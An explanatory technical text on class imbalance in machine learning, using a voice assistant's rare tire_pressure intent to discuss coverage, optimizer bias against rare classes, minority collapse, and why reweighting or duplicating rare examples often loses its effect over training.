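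The same reasoning suggests why a model learns so little about tire_pressure from ten utterances. If all ten happen to contain the word "my", the model has no evidence that "my" is optional, and duplicating them adds none. The proofs assume that subpopulations are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language and images.

Coupling can also fail when a model memorizes its rare examples without learning anything that carries over to the rest of their subpopulation. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study a model that has to tell cows from camels when most of the cows in its training data stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The model learns the background first because it is the easier signal, then fits the exceptions, such as a cow on sand, by memorizing the incidental details of each picture. It classifies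 every training picture correctly but labels new pictures of cows on sand as camels.

### Why a model may need fewer patterns

Feldman's third assumption, that a learner can't predict the label of a subpopulation it hasn't seen, is often too pessimistic. If a model has learned from other data that "under-inflated" and "low on air" mean similar things, it may need to see only one of these phrases in its tire_pressure examples.

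Feldman and colleagues make this point exact for a predictor that consists of a base classifier and a list of memorized exceptions. Its error is the missing mass within the region where the base classifier is wrong, so patterns the base classifier already handles add no error even if they never appear in the training data. Suppose it handles 40 of the 50 ways of asking about tires, and the other ten account for 20% of requests. Ten training examples leave 82% of that 20% unseen, so the error is 16% and recall is 84%. Without the base classifier, recall would be 18%.

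They also let a memorized example correct the answers for similar inputs. If the 50 patterns fall into eight equal groups, and one example is enough for a whole group, ten examples cover 74% of requests on average.

The size of these groups depends mainly on the model's internal features. Feldman notes that subpopulations needn't match categories people would name, because they arise from the representation the algorithm uses. His simplest example is a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. If every input lies closer to all the members of its own subpopulation than to any outsider, one example is enough to label the whole subpopulation correctly. But if the features place "Are my tires under-inflated" closer to a question about the weather than to any tire_pressure example, the tire_pressure examples won't help with it. Features learned by pretraining on large amounts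 of text can therefore greatly reduce how many patterns a developer has to collect.

Architecture also affects whether a network can use memorized rare examples in new combinations. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained small networks to add up the values of three pictured symbols. Ten of the symbols appeared only once in training, and each test input contained two of these, which no training input did. Networks that processed each picture separately before combining the results had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. A network that mixed the three pictures from the first layer had a loss of 23, although it fitted the training data almost perfectly. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevented memorization, raised the losses of the first group to between 0.6 and 2.9.

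If a language model can combine parts in the same way, it needs to see each part of a request but not every combination. For example, five ways of referring to the tires and ten ways of describing the problem combine into 50 patterns, but the model would need to see only the 15 parts. However, the networks in these experiments were small, and the paper's proofs cover only linear models.

Developers could in principle estimate the remaining error by counting only the singletons that the base classifier gets wrong. Feldman and colleagues prove that this works when the base classifier comes from a simple enough class, or when the set of inputs it gets wrong reveals little about the particular sample. Neither condition is likely to hold for a large network trained on the same ten examples. It will usually fit all ten, so there are no errors to count and the estimate is zero.

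### Separating the prior from coverage

If an assistant has poor recall on tire_pressure, a developer can find the main cause by running three checks on real requests held out from training.

The easiest first check is to lower the threshold for tire_pressure. If recall rises sharply with few false alarms, the prior was the main problem. If coverage is poor, the model ranks requests badly. Suppose it puts the 18% of tire requests with familiar patterns at the top and scatters the rest at random among the non-tire requests. The ROC area is then 0.59, and to reach 59% recall the assistant would have to send half of all non-tire requests to the tire feature.

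If the ranking is poor, the developer can compare recall on the training examples with recall on the new requests, using the same adjusted threshold for both. Low recall on both means the model hasn't learned even its training examples, so more training on them may help. High recall on the training examples but low recall on the new requests suggests that the examples don't cover enough of the slice. Feldman proves that the average memorization score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, so a wide gap means the model is relying on individual examples.

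A shortcut, such as the grass behind the cows, produces the same gap. On the celebrity faces that Sagawa and colleagues also used, Bayat and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for ordinary training. Their method uses predictions on held-out examples to find what the model has memorized, then adjusts the logits accordingly. It raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% with the same training images, so those images must have covered the group well enough, and the ordinary model had failed to use them. Reading the errors can therefore help distinguish poor coverage from a shortcut. Coverage is the likelier cause if the errors mostly involve wordings unlike any in the training set, whereas a shortcut is likelier if the wordings are familiar but some usual accompanying feature is missing.

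The most direct check is to compare the gain from adding real examples with the gain from adding copies. The developer trains one model on the ten original utterances, a second on ten copies of each, and a third on 100 real utterances. The second and third models have the same number of tire_pressure examples, and so the same training prior. If the second model outperforms the first, the gain comes from the prior or from the extra training on those examples. The third model's advantage over the second comes from the new utterances. For a model that recognizes only the patterns it has seen, they would raise recall from 18% to 87%.

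If collecting 90 more utterances is too expensive, ten more may be enough to see a trend. Twenty real examples cover 33% of the 50 patterns, compared with 18% for ten examples copied twice. On a test set of 20, that is a difference of only three requests, so the developer would need a larger test set or would need to repeat the experiment several times with different random samples.

A developer who can't collect new utterances can run the experiment in reverse on a common intent, such as play_music, which has 100 utterances. The developer keeps ten of them, copies those ten back up to 100, and retrains the model. The drop in recall shows how much play_music loses from having less varied utterances. This is only a rough estimate of what tire_pressure loses, since people may ask for music in many more ways than they ask about their tires.

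## Why does training learn rare categories late or too weakly?

Even with the right prior and good coverage, a model may do badly on a rare category because of how training proceeds. Frequent categories contribute most of each update, so the model usually learns to tell them apart first. If training then stops too soon, or a penalty on large weights limits what the model can fit, it may never learn the rare categories properly. The optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into weight changes, also affects how soon the model learns rare categories and what probability it finally gives them.

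### How frequent categories dominate the updates

The gradient measures how the loss changes as each weight changes, and gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the training loss is an average over examples, its gradient is an average too. If π_k is category k's share of the data and g_k is the average gradient over its examples, one step changes the weights by

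−η × (π₁g₁ + π₂g₂ + … + π_K g_K)

where η is the learning rate. For tire_pressure the factor π is 0.07%, so its ten utterances have little influence on any weight that the intent shares with others. Developers usually compute each step from a small random batch, and with 64 utterances per batch, about 96% of batches contain no tire_pressure utterance at all.

The first updates can make the model worse on a rare category. Under cross-entropy, training on an utterance raises the logit of its own intent in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other intent's logit in proportion to p, where p is the probability the model currently gives the intent whose logit is changing. An untrained assistant gives each of its 150 intents a probability of 1/150. The ten tire_pressure utterances therefore push the tire_pressure logit up by 9.9 in total, while the other 14,900 utterances push it down by 99.3.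 For play_music, the two nearly cancel, with 99.3 up and 98.7 down. The assistant therefore first learns that tire_pressure is rare, and its loss on those ten utterances may rise before it falls.

A larger learning rate doesn't solve the problem, as Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show with a toy example. Each category has one weight of its own and the same simple loss, w²/2, multiplied by the category's share of the data. After t steps of gradient descent, the weight is

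w_k(t) = (1 − ηπ_k)ᵗ × w_k(0)

and the ideal value is zero. A learning rate of 1/π₁ solves the most frequent category in a single step, and going far beyond it makes that category's weight overshoot and grow. At this rate, a category a tenth as common needs 44 steps to remove 99% of its error, and one a hundredth as common needs 459.

### The order of learning in a four-class model

The toy example treats categories separately, but a real network has to learn how they differ. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, study a model simple enough to solve exactly. They replace everything below the network's last layer with a free vector for each training example, reasoning that a very large network can produce almost any features that lower its training loss. Training adjusts these vectors and the last-layer weights together, using squared error instead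 of cross-entropy.

The labels form a table with one row per category and one column per example, with a 1 wherever the example belongs to the category. Subtracting each column's average and then applying the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, splits the table into independent patterns. Each pattern is a distinction the model has to learn, and its singular value σ measures the pattern's size. With two frequent and two rare categories, there are three distinctions: the frequent categories from each other, frequent from rare, and the rare categories from each other.

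If training starts from very small weights of size e^(−δ), the fraction of a distinction that the model has learned by time t is

a(t) = 1 / [1 + (σe^(2δ) − 1) × e^(−2σt)]

This stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly at a time proportional to 1/σ. The start is slow because both layers begin near zero and each layer's gradient is proportional to the size of the other. As the layers grow, their gradients grow too, and this happens faster when σ is large.

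At an imbalance ratio of R, the singular value for the frequent categories is √R times the one for the rare categories, so the model learns to tell the frequent categories apart √R times sooner than the rare ones. The table gives the learning times for R = 10, in units of the time needed to separate the rare categories without reweighting.

| Distinction | Singular value | Time, ordinary loss | Time, reweighted loss |
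|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent from each other | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Frequent from rare | 2.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Rare from each other | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The same algebra gives a rough estimate for the voice assistant, whose imbalance ratio is also 10. The singular value that separates tire_pressure from the rest is about a third as large as the other singular values, so the assistant would take about three times as long to learn this distinction as to learn to tell the common intents apart. By then, overall accuracy would have almost stopped improving, so a developer watching it might end training too early.

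For the last column of the table, Zhao and Thrampoulidis weight each example by one over the square root of its category's frequency. The longest learning time is then at most 41% longer than the shortest, however large R is. Without reweighting, it is √R times the shortest, which is 216% longer for R = 10 and 900% longer for R = 100. Their equations imply that full inverse-frequency weights would overcorrect, and the model would separate the rare categories √R times sooner than the frequent ones.

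Reweighting does not change the end point of this model. The model has enough dimensions to fit every label exactly, and once it does, the error on each example is zero regardless of its weight. Reweighting therefore helps only before training converges, and in experiments on real networks, its benefit also often fades as training converges.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested this account by training a small convolutional network on four digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two of the digits had 100 training images each, and the other two had ten each. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss on the rare digits rose early in training. The network separated the two frequent digits by step 40 and the frequent digits from the rare ones by step 150, but it separated the two rare digits only at step 183, after roughly 50 passes through the data. With reweighting, it learned all of these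 distinctions by about step 70.

In the experiment, the categories separated in the order the theory predicts, but the timing differed. In the model, separating frequent categories from rare ones takes about 1.35 times as long as separating the frequent ones from each other. In the experiment, it took nearly four times as long. The experiment also used cross-entropy, full inverse-frequency weights and the Adam optimizer, none of which the theory covers, so it supports the general picture more than the √R law.

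The difficulty of the categories also matters. The network learned rare digits much sooner when they were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart, than when they were 2 and 3. Reweighting sped up learning of the rare digits in every combination Zhao and Thrampoulidis tried. Their theory covers only the fit to the training data, but confusion matrices on test images developed in a similar order.

### Rare words under gradient descent and Adam

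A language model is also a classifier. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, most of them rare. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so rare tokens together make up a large share of text. If the model learns them slowly, its average loss falls slowly too. In a two-category problem with 1% positives, by contrast, slow progress on the positives would barely affect the average loss.

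Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random batch of data, barely reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it in every group. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients moves about as far in a step as one with large gradients.

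To check that imbalance caused the difference, they added it to MNIST, a dataset that is normally easy. They kept the ten digit classes, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by stamping a barcode in the corner of existing images. Half of the images then belonged to classes a thousand times rarer than the others. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam made progress on both halves. Both optimizers used the full dataset at every step, so the gap can't come from random batches that miss the rare classes.

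Adam's main advantage seems to come from the direction of its steps. Sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient, performed about as well as Adam. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less. Giving more weight to the loss on rare classes also improved SGD.

The same paper proves a similar result for a simplified problem in which all the examples of a category are identical and no two categories share features. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss on category k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the category's share of the training examples and t is training time. A category a hundredth as common therefore takes a hundred times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the category's frequency.

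Imbalance alone doesn't always slow gradient descent. If all the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning they share almost no features, the model learns each one separately and fits every class quickly. The tire_pressure utterances don't meet this condition because they share words such as "check", "my" and "low" with other intents. Kunstner and colleagues measured mainly training loss, although the validation loss of their language model behaved similarly.

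In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) work out how the delay grows with vocabulary size. Their model predicts each word from the one before it and is trained with squared error. Under Zipf's law, words ranked 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 each account for about the same share of the initial loss. After t steps, gradient descent has learned roughly the t most common words, so each equal reduction in the loss takes several times as many steps as the one before.

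With a vocabulary of d words, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to d^(1−ε) to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its starting value. When ε is small, this is almost proportional to d. Sign descent needs a number proportional to √d. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the formulas give about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 200 for sign descent to reach one tenth of the initial error. In tests on web text, the number of steps grew roughly as predicted.

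Sign descent loses this advantage when rare words are rarer than Zipf's law implies. For instance, if frequency falls with the square of a word's rank, most of the loss comes from a few common words, which gradient descent learns quickly. The number of steps gradient descent needs then doesn't depend on vocabulary size, while sign descent still needs about √d steps. Sign descent also needs a step size chosen for the length of the run, because with a fixed step it eventually jumps back and forth around the solution.

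A newer optimizer, Muon, improves on Adam for rare facts. It splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions and makes them equally large. In the four-class model, the network learned rare distinctions late because their singular values were small, and Muon removes such differences in size from the update. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. All the optimizers did well on the people who appeared often, but on those who appeared rarely, Muon did much better than Adam, and Adam did better than SGD.

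Most of Muon's gain over Adam came from a few parts of the network. In a separate experiment on web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam and 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and two of the four kinds of attention matrix gave 3.59. Earlier research identified these parts as where such models store facts. Using Muon only for the other two kinds of attention matrix gave 3.89.

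Wang and colleagues also analyse a one-layer model that stores facts of two frequencies. Muon learns all the facts almost equally well, while gradient descent learns the frequent ones much better than the rare ones. Adam, which they simplify to sign descent, can produce either result, depending on whether the vectors that represent different facts overlap. Kunstner and colleagues proved that sign descent is insensitive to frequency when categories share no features, and this analysis suggests that the condition matters. The biography task mainly tests recall of stored facts, though, so it is weaker evidence of how well a model would recognize a new way of asking about tires.

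### When the probability settles too low

Adam may learn rare tokens faster but still end up giving them too little probability. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) traces this underestimate to the division that makes Adam fast. The analysis starts with a model that ignores context and has one adjustable logit per token. Suppose a token appears exactly once in every N batches of B tokens, so its frequency is q = 1/(NB), and the model gives it probability p.

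Every batch pushes the token's logit down in proportion to p, and the batch that contains the token also pushes it up in proportion to 1/B. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when Np = 1/B, which means p = q, so the model settles on the right probability.

RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, divides each push by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. This average jumps when the token appears, then shrinks by a factor β₂ with every batch until the token appears again. The upward push is therefore divided by a large number, and the downward pushes that follow are divided by smaller and smaller ones. Kar measures the gap between appearances against the optimizer's memory of about 1/(1 − β₂) steps:

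κ = (1 − β₂) / (qB)

By the time a fraction s of the gap has passed, the running average has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−κs), which makes the downward push e^(κs/2) times as large as it would be with a constant divisor. Averaged over the whole gap, this factor is 2(e^(κ/2) − 1)/κ. The pushes can balance only if p is smaller by the same factor, so

p/q = κ / [2(e^(κ/2) − 1)]

The ratio is 0.98 at κ = 0.1, 0.77 at κ = 1, 0.22 at κ = 5 and 0.03 at κ = 10. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

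For tire_pressure with batches of 64 utterances, κ is only 0.02 at the common setting β₂ = 0.999, so the effect is negligible. At β₂ = 0.95, which some language model developers use, κ is about 1.2 and the ratio is 0.74. Reducing the batch to 16 utterances as well would raise κ to 4.7 and lower the ratio to 0.25, a shortfall of about 1.4 logits. A model's effective prior could fall below the label frequencies in this way.

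The formula assumes the token appears at regular intervals. When Kar let tokens appear at random, the formula worked fairly well for κ below 1 but underestimated the effect for κ above 1. Some random gaps are far longer than average, and the downward push grows disproportionately with gap length. In a simulation with 5,000 tokens, RMSProp gave tokens near κ = 5 only about 3% of their true frequency, compared with the formula's prediction of 22%. Adam behaved much like RMSProp, while plain SGD stayed close to the true frequencies.

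Kar then trained a small language model on artificial text with known word probabilities. The middle column below gives the average probability (geometric mean) the model assigned to the rarest tokens, as a share of their true frequency. The last column gives how far the model's predictions were overall from the true probabilities, where zero is a perfect match.

| Optimizer | Rare tokens, share of true frequency | Distance from true probabilities |
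|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |

The 80% for SGD probably reflects unfinished training, since its balance point is unbiased. Adam with β₂ = 0.999 came closer on rare tokens but fitted the true probabilities less well overall, so the bias on rare tokens can't explain all the differences in the last column. Kar doesn't isolate how much of the difference comes from rare tokens.

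These results are compatible with those of Kunstner and colleagues, who measured how fast the loss falls, because Kar calculates where the probability finally settles. Suppose a rare word has a 50% chance of coming next in some context. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives it a probability of 1/50,000, for a loss of 10.8, while the best achievable average loss on that word is 0.7. If Adam learns the context but leaves the word at 22% of its proper probability, the loss is 2.2. That is much lower than the loss of a model that hasn't yet learned the word, but higher than the loss SGD could eventually reach.

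It isn't yet clear how much this matters in large language models. With millions of tokens in a batch, κ exceeds 1 only for extremely rare tokens. Kar expects it to exceed 1 for a substantial part of the vocabulary when developers fine-tune on small batches with β₂ = 0.95. The effect should also be weaker in a classifier that fits all its training examples exactly, because the pushes in both directions then shrink towards zero. Developers can reduce the effect by raising β₂, using larger batches or training the output bias with SGD. Switching to Muon may not help, because developers usually keep Adam for the output layer.

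### Minority collapse

A network can learn rare categories slowly or give them too little probability. Under extreme imbalance, it may never learn to tell them apart. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted this from a simplified model in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* and then found it in real networks.

A classifier's last layer has one vector for each category, and the logit measures how well an example's features align with that vector. When the categories are equal in size and training continues long after the network has fitted its examples, the features and vectors tend towards a regular arrangement called neural collapse. The features of each category's examples converge on a single point. These points are equally far from their common centre and, measured from there, as far apart in angle as possible. Each last-layer vector points in the direction from the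 centre to its category's point. With ten categories, the angle between any two vectors is about 96 degrees.

Imbalance breaks this symmetry. Fang and colleagues considered datasets in which all the frequent categories are one size and all the rare ones are another. As the imbalance ratio rises, the angles between the rare categories' vectors shrink, and above a certain ratio they reach zero. For any given input, the network then gives every rare category the same probability, so it can only guess among them. They call this minority collapse. They proved it only in the limit of infinite imbalance, but it also appeared at finite ratios in experiments and in numerical solutions of their model.

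Collapse also requires a limit on the size of the weights, such as weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Separating two rare categories lowers the loss on their few examples but uses some of the limited weight size. As the categories become a smaller share of the data, the reduction in loss shrinks until it no longer justifies that use. Collapse therefore starts at a lower ratio when weight decay is stronger or when more of the categories are in the frequent group. The four-class model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis has no such penalty, so it always separates the rare categories eventually.

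One network with seven frequent and three rare categories collapsed at a ratio of 3,000 on photographs of clothing and 5,000 on CIFAR-10. The voice assistant's ratio of 10 is far lower, and it has only one rare intent, so there is no second rare intent to confuse with the first. If its developers added twenty such intents, the angles between them would probably be somewhat too small, since Fang and colleagues found smaller angles even below the ratio at which collapse occurs.

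In another experiment, they kept five or six training images for each rare category and raised the ratio from 1 to 1,000 by adding only images of frequent ones. Accuracy on the rare categories fell, in some cases below 10%. Poor coverage can't explain the drop, because the rare categories had as many training images as before. Some of it is due to the prior, because the networks assigned many rare images to frequent categories.

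With weight decay, copying rare examples changes where training ends up. In the simplified model, copying each rare example w times has the same effect as having w times as many of them, and enough copies restore the symmetric arrangement. On the clothing images at a ratio of 1,000, copying raised accuracy on the rare categories from 20% to 57% in the best case and from 5.5% to 8.1% in the worst. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Fang and colleagues report whichever of four copying rates did best on the test images. Copying until the categories were equal in size never worked best. Even when copying restores the angles between the vectors, six distinct images cover little of a rare category's variety.

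### Reweighting towards equal loss

Work on neural collapse has also suggested a new target for reweighting, which is equal average loss across categories. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* that every category has the same average loss in the symmetric arrangement, so a network whose losses stay unequal can't reach it. But equal losses don't guarantee that arrangement, because a model that did equally badly on every category would also have equal losses.

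Their method recalculates the weights in every batch so that each category's loss, after weighting, is close to the average. A second factor gives more weight to categories that have appeared in fewer batches. They compared the method with simpler weights on versions of CIFAR-100 with three imbalance ratios, testing on balanced data:

| Weights | Ratio 50 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
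| None | 45.5% | 41.6% | 36.8% |
| Inverse frequency | 47.7% | 38.2% | 25.3% |
| Inverse square root of frequency | 47.9% | 42.5% | 35.7% |
| Equal-loss method | 52.6% | 47.9% | 43.1% |

Inverse-frequency weights did worse than no weights at the two higher ratios. The square-root weights, which even out learning speeds in the four-class model, made little difference at those ratios. The equal-loss method helped at all three ratios and brought the last-layer vectors closer to the symmetric arrangement than the other tested weightings did.

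The reason for the gain is less clear than the theory suggests. The first part of the method equalizes the weighted losses rather than the losses themselves. Without the optional term that keeps weights near their starting values, it gives a category with twice the average loss half the usual weight, so it can reduce the influence of a rare category that the model handles poorly. Yet at a ratio of 100, using only this part raised accuracy to 46.7%, and using only the factor for infrequent categories raised it to 45.4%.

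The method also helps little with the rarest categories in a larger dataset, ImageNet-LT. It raised overall accuracy there from 44.1% to 46.4%, but reached only 8.3% on the rarest categories, compared with 66.8% on the most frequent. Zhu and colleagues reached 28.2% on rare categories of the same dataset by shifting the logits of a trained model. The two studies trained their networks differently, but the difference between 8.3% and 28.2% is large enough to suggest trying this kind of prior correction before a more elaborate weighting scheme.

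## When does duplicating rare examples help, and why does the effect often fade?

Upsampling shows a model each rare example m times as often, either by duplicating it in the dataset or by sampling it more frequently. Reweighting instead multiplies the loss on each rare example by m. Both give the model the same training objective, because the losses on m identical examples add up to m times the loss on one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Upsample or Upweight?* for full gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset.

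Since copies contain no new inputs, they mainly raise the prior for the copied class. In the earlier example, the model gave tires a probability of 17% for "Is the pressure low?", because 20 of the 119 training utterances with that wording were about tires. If the developer makes each tire utterance appear 11 times, the counts become 220 and 99, and the probability rises to 69%, which is right when 10% of requests are about tires. This adds log 11, or 2.4, to the log odds, the same change that post-hoc logit adjustment would make without retraining.

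In theory, duplication is a slower way to correct the prior. Its effect in real training can be larger or smaller than this, depending on how noisy the updates are, how long training lasts and whether the model can fit all of its data.

### Copies, weights and noisy gradients

Upsampling and reweighting behave differently with small random batches. Suppose 1% of examples are rare and the developer wants them to count for half of the objective. With upsampling, half the draws are rare examples, each with ordinary weight. With reweighting, only one draw in a hundred is a rare example, and its gradient is multiplied by 50. The average update is the same, but with reweighting the rare examples contribute through occasional large updates.

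An, Ying and Zhu (2020) quantify the difference in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*. If a group makes up a share f of the data and should count for a share a of the objective, its contribution to the average squared gradient is proportional to a with resampling and to a²/f with reweighting. For the 1% group, which should count for half the objective, these values are 0.5 and 25.

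They also show that the jolts can push training to the wrong solution. In their example, a single parameter can settle at 1, the better solution, or at −1. The group that pulls it towards 1 should count for 60% of the objective but makes up only 10% of the data, so reweighting multiplies its gradients by six. At a learning rate of 0.5, each example from this group then moves the parameter three times the distance to 1, which leaves it twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, it goes to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. From there, the other group pulls it to −1, where it stays. With resampling, each example from the scarce group halves the distance to 1.

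Li, Xu and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained a model to translate English into Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and Romanian, with 600,000. The size of the gradient varied less between batches with upsampling (a variance of 0.62) than with reweighting (2.25). The model also learned faster with upsampling. But when they paired Romanian with French and upsampled the Romanian data heavily, the model began to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. With enough training, the two methods reached the same validation loss, as the equivalence predicts.

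*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) points out that duplication can put several copies of one example in the same batch, which makes the batch gradient noisier than it would be with independent examples.

### Why the boundary drifts back

A different problem appears when the model can fit every training example. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two categories) is log(1 + e^(−z)), where the margin z is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up all its scores, so the scores keep growing. For large z the loss is close to e^(−z), so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins. The boundary therefore moves towards the maximum-margin boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides.

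In one dimension, suppose the common examples reach up to 0 and the only rare example sits at 4. The model scores an input x as w(x − b), where b is the boundary and w is the steepness. With m copies of the rare example, the part of the loss that matters is about

e^(−wb) + m × e^(−w(4 − b))

which is lowest at

b = 2 − log(m) / (2w)

With one copy, the boundary is at 2. More copies push it towards the common examples, but the push shrinks as w grows.

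| Steepness w | Boundary, one copy | Boundary, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

Suppose the rare class really starts at 1. At a steepness of 2.3, the model trained with 100 copies identifies every rare input. With further training, the boundary drifts back to 2, and the model misses every rare input between 1 and 2, just as it would with a single copy. Adding one new rare example at 2 would put the final boundary at 1, which no number of copies can do.

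Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear classifiers. On separable data (data that some boundary divides without error), gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction whatever the weights, as long as they lie between fixed positive limits. The distance from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, and the weights affect only the constant factor. This is so slow that going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the distance.

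*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), a paper on choosing treatments for individual patients, extends the result to a class of overparameterized networks. The weights do not change the limiting problem, though they may influence which solution the network reaches if there are several. Zhao and Thrampoulidis caution that such proofs cover few kinds of network and that the limiting behavior appears only very late in training.

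The weights keep their effect when no boundary can separate the data. The utterances of "Is the pressure low?" are identical but have different labels, so the model can't fit them all, and with eleven copies its estimate stays at 69% however long it trains. Xu and colleagues prove that, on the part of the data that can't be separated, the weights determine what the classifier converges to. But real utterances often differ by a word or two, and a large model can use those differences to fit every label.

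### How long the effect lasts in real networks

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that the effect fades in networks of practical size. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights from 1:256 to 256:1. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

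The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks with the same weighting but different random starting points. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement between weightings, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine starting points for each one, which removes much of the randomness. Still, varying the relative weights over a 65,000-fold range seems to have changed the labels little more than varying the random starting point did.

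The effect didn't depend on the classes being perfectly distinct. With 5% of the training images mislabelled, the network could still fit them all, and the weights still had little influence. In another test, most images of one animal were discarded and the relative weight of the remaining ones was raised to compensate, but the network still favoured the animal with more images.

However, the effect faded only after much more training than developers usually do. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to stabilize, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. An assistant trained for a few passes on copied tire_pressure utterances may therefore still have much of the intended shift. Stopping early preserves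 the shift, but the developer then has to use held-out utterances that aren't copies of training ones to choose when to stop.

An L2 penalty on large weights also restored part of the effect. In the one-dimensional case, it does this by keeping w from growing. If the penalty holds w at 5, for example, 100 copies keep the boundary at 1.54 permanently. This is also why copying could undo some of the minority collapse in the networks that Fang and colleagues trained with weight decay. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the size of the weights and didn't restore the effect. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, stayed sensitive to the weights placed on examples, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton couldn't establish.

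They see the dependence on L2 as a drawback, and the table above supports this view. If a developer relaxes the penalty until w rises from 5 to 10, the same number of copies produces half the shift.

### Why the final boundary can be bad for rare classes

With many features, the maximum-margin classifier can do very badly on the rare class, even though a boundary midway between the nearest examples of each class seems fair to both. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, attribute this failure to noise from the common examples, which overwhelms what the classifier has learned about the rare class.

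A simplified calculation shows how this happens. When each input has very many random features, different examples barely overlap, and the maximum-margin classifier is roughly the sum of the common examples minus the sum of the rare ones. Suppose there are 1,000 common and ten rare examples, and each adds one unit of signal about its own class and one unit of random noise. The signal then totals 1,000 for the common class and ten for the rare class, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of examples, to about 32. New common examples score on average 31 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, but new rare examples score only 0.3, so the classifier gets 38% of them wrong even though it fits all its training data.

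Copying the ten rare examples a hundred times wouldn't change this classifier. Discarding 990 common examples would cut the noise to about 4.5 and give an error of 1.3% on each class. But the best remedy here is to keep all the data and move the threshold. The two classes' average scores are about 32 standard deviations apart, so a threshold halfway between them makes almost no errors. Mor and Carmon likewise find that post-hoc logit adjustment overcomes the imbalance in their model.

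They also point out that the logit-adjusted loss, which builds the correction into training, converges to the same maximum-margin classifier as ordinary cross-entropy. Its effect should therefore fade as the effect of copying does, while an adjustment made after training lasts. Menon and colleagues' gains with the adjusted loss are compatible with this, since practical training usually stops long before the model converges to that classifier.

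Requiring a wider margin for the rare class also has a lasting effect. If the rare example at 4 must be three times as far from the boundary as the common example at 0, the boundary settles at 1. Mor and Carmon find that carefully tuned logit adjustment does better than this margin adjustment when all classes are equally easy to recognize or when the larger classes are easier, but margin adjustment may do better in other cases.

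Changing the loss itself can also keep the weights effective. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the fading on the exponential tail of cross-entropy and propose a loss that falls more slowly, for example as 1/z. If only the examples at 0 and 4 mattered, this loss would be lowest at

b = 4 / (1 + √m)

The steepness w has dropped out of the formula. Nine copies put the boundary at 1, and it stays there as the scores grow.

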